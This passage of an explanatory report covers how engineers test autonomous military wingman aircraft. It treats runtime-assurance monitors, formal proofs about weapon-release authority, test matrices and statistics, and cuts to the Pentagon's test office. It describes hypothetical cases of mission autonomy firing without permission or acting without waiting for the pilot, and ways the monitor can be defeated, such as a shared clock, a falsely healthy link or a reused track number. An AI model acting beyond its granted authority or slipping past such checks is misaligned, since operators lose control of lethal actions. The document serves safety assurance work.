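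This arrangement, runtime assurance, has four parts. In a wingman, the complex controller is the mission autonomy, which proposes manoeuvres and weapon releases. A monitor compares each proposal with fixed limits, a switching rule determines when to intervene, and a simple backup program then takes over the flying. Engineers do not need to predict what the mission autonomy will propose, as long as the other three parts can handle any proposal. Auto GCAS and the X-62A's safety trips work in much the same way.

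A good switching rule switches to the backup only at the last moment when the backup could still keep the aircraft within its limits. Suppose a wingman has to stay south of a line and is flying straight at it at 250 metres a second. In a level 5 g turn, the backup needs about 1,300 metres to bring the wingman parallel to the line, plus 250 metres for a one-second delay. The monitor can therefore leave the mission autonomy in control until the wingman is about 1,550 metres from the line, plus a margin for navigation errors. With a 2 g turn, the monitor would have to switch at about 3,900 metres.

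Weapons need no such prediction. The monitor controls a gate in the release circuit and opens it only for a valid permission. On a patrol where the lead pilot has not selected any target, a link loss might go like this:

| Seconds since the last valid message | Event | Monitor's response |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Messages due every second have stopped | Marks the link as interrupted |
| 10 | The mission autonomy tries to fire at a new contact | Keeps the gate closed and lets the flight continue |
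| 30 | The lost-link timer runs out | Allows only tasks that the pilot approved in advance |
| 50 | The mission autonomy heads for the line while searching | Has the backup turn the wingman away, then hands the flying back |
| 70 | The signal returns | Keeps the lost-link limits until an operator confirms control |

Engineers can check the monitor because it doesn't take into account why the mission autonomy is approaching a limit. For the same reason, it cannot make the wingman defer to the pilot when the aircraft is well inside the limits. For example, the wingman could leave a tanker undefended without waiting for the pilot's answer and never come near a limit.

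Published flight results cover flying limits much more than authority. Auto GCAS has a long record of test recoveries, but there appears to be no comparable public record for a monitor that blocks unauthorised shots or enforces lost-link limits.

Engineers also have to show that the monitor does not fail together with the software it checks. Suppose the mission autonomy wrongly commands a shot in 1 link loss out of 1,000, and the monitor misses 1 in 1,000 of those commands. If the failures are independent, a wrongful shot follows 1 link loss in a million. But if both programs read the same clock, and a clock error makes an expired permission look valid in 1 link loss out of 20,000, that error alone causes 50 wrongful shots per million link losses. The monitor therefore needs its own clock and, ideally, its own evidence about the link and the target.

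### Authority as a set of states

Because the monitor is small, engineers can also use formal verification, which proves mathematically that a system obeys a stated rule in every possible case. They first describe authority as a state machine, a list of the conditions the system can be in and the events that move it from one to another. In its directive on autonomy in weapons, the Department of Defense calls a variable that reflects the system's status an "operating state" and a table of the possible moves between states a "state transition matrix".

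A very small state machine for firing at one target has four states:

| State | Events that end it | Weapon release |
|---|---|---|
| Link working, no permission | Pilot permits an attack; link fails | Blocked |
| Link working, permission held | Permission expires or pilot cancels it; link fails | Possible |
| Link lost, earlier permission held | Permission expires; operator restores contact | Possible |
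| Link lost, no permission | Operator restores contact | Blocked |

The most important rule is that whenever the link is lost and no prior authority exists, weapon release stays blocked. In symbols:

□((L ∧ ¬A) → B)

L means that the link is lost, A that a valid earlier permission covers this target, and B that release is blocked. The symbols ∧, ¬ and → mean "and", "not" and "implies", and □ means that the statement is true at every moment of every possible mission.

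This rule would still allow software to grant itself a permission while the link is lost, making A true, and then fire. A second rule has to prevent this: if the link is lost and there is no permission, there must still be none at the next step unless the link has returned. An aircraft that can never fire would satisfy both rules, so engineers should also prove that the gate can open when the pilot has given a valid permission.

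A model checker is a program that checks every state the machine can reach. Three link conditions, four kinds of permission, three possible holders of control, six mission phases and two gate positions give up to 432 combinations, which a computer can check almost instantly. If the checker finds a violation, it lists the steps that led there. It can find sequences that testers might fly for years without trying. For example, the rules might let only the current holder of control authorise a shot, while the gate checks only the permission's expiry time. If a lead pilot permits an attack and then hands the wingman to a controller who does not renew the permission, and the link fails, the wingman can still fire.

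The proof holds however badly the mission autonomy behaves, because the model lets it request a shot at any moment. But L and A are values in a computer's memory, and either can be wrong. Suppose a wingman has a mode for shooting down incoming missiles by itself, approved for use only while an operator can stop it. If a receiver fault makes a dead link look healthy, L stays false and the mode stays on, so the wingman follows the rule even though nobody can stop it.

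A mistake about the target can be worse. The permission might refer to track 12, an enemy fighter. If the tracking software loses the fighter for 40 seconds and then assigns that number to an airliner, the gate opens because the permission for track 12 is still valid. The proof also assumes that the real code and circuits match the model. Testers still have to check that match and measure how often the aircraft misjudges its link or its target.

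### Looking for failures before building

Testers can only check for failures they think of, and some failures are easier to find on a diagram than in flight. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes a way to find, during design, failures in how people and machines interact. "Left shifting" is an engineers' term for doing work earlier in a project.

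The method has five steps. Engineers draw the activities of the human and the machine in parallel lanes, then mark each point where one passes information to the other. At each point, they go through a general list of failures, then adapt the list to the system they are designing. Finally, they trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

Some items on the list come from questions about the machine's output, such as whether it changes sharply when the input changes slightly, whether it conveys uncertainty, and whether it worsens gradually or suddenly in unfamiliar conditions. Engineers also ask whether the human uses the output as the designers intended.

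Larwood and colleagues apply this to an imaginary AI assistant that recommends landing sequences to an air traffic controller. If a recommendation takes too long to understand, a busy controller may follow it blindly or ignore the assistant from then on. One possible cause is that small changes in the data keep altering the recommended sequence.

A wingman's authority could be unstable in the same way. If software treats the link as lost whenever half or fewer of the messages arrive, a link that hovers around half would switch the wingman between waiting for orders and acting alone every few seconds. For this kind of problem, Larwood and colleagues suggest hysteresis, which requires a value to move well past the threshold before the system switches back. Requiring an operator to end the lost-link state has a similar effect.

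The paper does not show that the method finds failures that ordinary safety reviews miss. It also leaves some questions about timing for later work, although most of the questions a delayed link raises are about timing. But finding an unstable threshold with the method takes only a few hours and a diagram, and testers can use the resulting list of failures to decide what to try.

### What to test

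A test matrix combines link faults with mission phases. Testers should write down what the wingman ought to do in each combination before they run the trial, so that nobody can explain away a bad result afterwards. Part of one might look like this:

| Link fault | On patrol | Approaching a selected target | After permission to fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders arrive 20 seconds late | Follow those that have not expired | Check that the target still matches the order | Reject a permission that expired on the way |
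| Wingman can send but not receive | Report the silence and start the timer | Continue only within the pilot's limits | Fire only at the selected target, before the permission expires |
| Enemy sends forged orders | Reject and report them | Keep the original target | Ignore any forged extension |
| Two operators disagree | Follow the holder of control, but leave closed airspace | Ask the holder of control to confirm | Hold fire if either orders it |

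Testers then vary the pilot's behaviour within each combination of link fault and mission phase. The simulated pilot may answer promptly and correctly, be too busy to reply, rely on outdated information, be wrong, or keep changing the order. Seven link faults, six mission phases and five pilot behaviours make 210 combinations, and varying the weather or the number of wingmen adds more.

A wingman that always held fire would pass every trial that tests for unauthorised shots. The test matrix therefore also needs trials in which the wingman should fire, such as when the link is lost but the selected target is clearly visible and the permission to fire is valid for another five minutes.

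Only trials in which the operator and the mission autonomy disagree test deference, so testers need a record of what the autonomy would have done without the order. If the operator and the autonomy disagree in one trial out of 20, testers need 600,000 trials to get 30,000 useful ones. They can reduce that number by choosing situations likely to cause disagreement, but their sample is then no longer typical of ordinary missions.

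### Thirty thousand trials

The figure of 30,000 comes from a simple calculation. If a wingman's true failure rate is p, the chance that it passes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p for which that chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If n trials produce no failures, testers can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The approximation works when this upper limit is small, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is close to −3. After 300 trials without a failure, testers can claim a rate below 1 in 100. To claim a rate below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 if one trial fails.

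Flying 30,000 link-loss trials would take more than 11 years at ten trials per flight and five flights a week. Simulating them at ten minutes each would take about two days on 100 computers. Simulating 30,000 trials for each of the 210 combinations would take about six weeks on 1,000 computers, which a large programme could manage.

Even one wrongful shot per 10,000 lost links may be too many. The U.S. Air Force eventually wants about 1,000 wingmen. If each lost its link once a day in a war, that rate would produce one wrongful shot every ten days on average. This is a strong reason to prove that the gate works instead of relying on trials alone.

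The rule also requires independent trials. Running 50 scenarios 600 times each produces 30,000 results. But if the scenario largely determines whether the wingman fails, testers learn little more than they would from 50 trials, and the bound is closer to 6% than to 0.01%.

### Cases that the simulator leaves out

A bound on the failure rate from simulated trials holds only for the conditions the simulator includes. Suppose it leaves out conditions that occur in 1% of real link losses, such as an unusual pattern of jamming. If the wingman fails in all of those cases, its real failure rate could be just over 1%, about a hundred times the bound testers calculated. More trials in the same simulator would not reveal this.

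Flights should therefore test the simulator as well as the aircraft. Before each flight, engineers can use the simulator to predict how long the dropouts will last, when the monitor will intervene and how quickly the pilot will answer. If these predictions are repeatedly wrong, the simulator's results should be given less weight, however many trials it has run. Engineers should also compare the simulated operators with real pilots in the same way.

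The measured failure rate may understate the risk from an enemy, because it is an average over situations that testers chose, and an enemy can choose others. If a wingman fails only when a forged message arrives within half a second of a dropout, random tests may put the rate at 1 in 100,000. But an enemy who discovers the weakness can send the message at that moment every time.

Testing should therefore include a deliberate search for failures. A team playing the enemy could study the software, control the jammers and adjust its attack after each attempt, while a search program tries small changes to the situations that came closest to failure. The rule of three does not apply here because the situations are not picked at random, so it is hard to estimate a failure rate from a search that finds nothing. But finding one failure is more useful than thousands of routine successes, because engineers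 can fix it.

The Department of Defense already requires testing against "adaptive adversaries" that take realistic countermeasures, and analysis of behaviour that designers did not anticipate. Those requirements cover semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones, so they apply to a wingman even when a pilot selects its targets.

### When an update needs new tests

Suppliers will keep changing a wingman's software after it enters service, and each change could invalidate the results of earlier trials. After the first round of operational testing, in which military users try the weapon in realistic conditions, the directive requires enough testing of each further change to show that it has not degraded critical safety features. This testing must also identify any new operating states, using automated tools such as simulation wherever feasible.

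The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads the Pentagon's independent test office, can order more testing. Each new or revised operating state then needs its own tests, and changes to the state transition matrix may require a new operational test of the whole system.

Suppose an update lets a wingman finish a reconnaissance task after its link fails, when previously it could only return home. This adds a new operating state, and testers would have to find out how the wingman behaves in it. Suppose another update lets a wingman that is already returning home turn back and resume an attack. This adds only a transition between existing states, but it could justify retesting the whole system because the aircraft could now resume firing while out of contact.

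Retraining is harder to classify. A retrained network may have the same states and transitions, yet wait for the pilot much less often. The general duty to protect safety features would cover a change that weakened the ban on unauthorised shots, but it is less clear whether it would cover one that made the wingman leave its tanker slightly too readily. Engineers could settle this by agreeing in advance how much the results may change on a fixed set of disagreements between pilot and aircraft, then rerunning that set after each update.

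As on the X-62A, keeping the monitor separate makes frequent updates easier. The proof about weapon release still holds after any update that does not change the monitor, its gate, or the information they rely on. Testers can then focus on the mission choices that the monitor does not control.

### Fewer people to check the tests

These rules give the test office a lot of discretion, so they depend on the office having enough qualified staff. Congress created it in 1983, after scandals over poorly tested weapons, and its director reports to both the defense secretary and Congress. The office sets testing standards, approves test plans for major programmes and judges whether the results are good enough.

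In May 2025, Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* reports that he argued the office performed redundant functions and slowed the delivery of new weapons. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) adds that he expected the cuts to save $300 million a year.

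GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit for Congress, gives figures that add up to 89 authorised civilian positions in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. Air warfare positions fell from 14 to 4, then rose to 6. The number of weapon programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 to 173.

A letter to Hegseth that the Office of Senator Warren (2026) published in August cites a larger fall, from 126 positions to 30, apparently from a different baseline. It also quotes GAO's findings that some staff took on programmes in areas they did not know well, and that the test office lost access to its central test data for about two months after Hegseth ended a support contract. GAO also found that the office now has too little secure workspace for classified programmes, which could matter for American wingmen because their communications requirements were classified in 2022.

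Hegseth has a reasonable point about speed, since slow testing can leave pilots flying older and less capable aircraft. The armed services also run their own tests, so wingmen are still tested even with a smaller office. But the services should not be left to judge deference on their own, because whoever chooses the scenarios, the simulator and the definition of a failure can make almost any wingman look obedient, and an outsider needs time and expertise to notice.

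The Pentagon proposed a further cut for 2027. Its budget document *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (Department of War, 2026) requests $112.4 million for operational testing oversight, a third of the $336.1 million that Congress provided for 2026. A law passed for 2026 requires the Pentagon to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's duties.

By mid-November, Congress had not decided on the proposed budget cut, and most of the staff cuts of 2025 remained in place. A June draft from the House Appropriations Committee (2026) would give the office $15 million more than the Pentagon requested, but still 62% less than in 2026. The Senate's spending bill was still a draft on 15 November (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). Four days later, DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was operating under a continuing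 resolution, a stopgap that normally extends the previous year's funding.

Outsiders can also see less of the office's work. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, says that the office removed all its public reports from its website. For a wingman, the office could publish the number of required trials and the number failed without showing an enemy how to cause a failure.

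According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate committee's draft defence policy bill would write testing criteria for autonomous weapons into law and make the office responsible for ensuring that the weapons work as expected against adaptive enemies. The watchdog group POGO (2026) reports that by September the bill had stalled before reaching the Senate floor after a vote of 50 to 46, although negotiators could still use its text.

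The draft would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. For a wingman, the most useful entries would be the shots the monitor blocked. If monitors recorded five blocked attempts in 1,000 real link losses, engineers would know that the mission autonomy tries to fire without authority in about 0.5% of link losses. They could learn this before anyone was hurt, and from situations that simulations had not covered.
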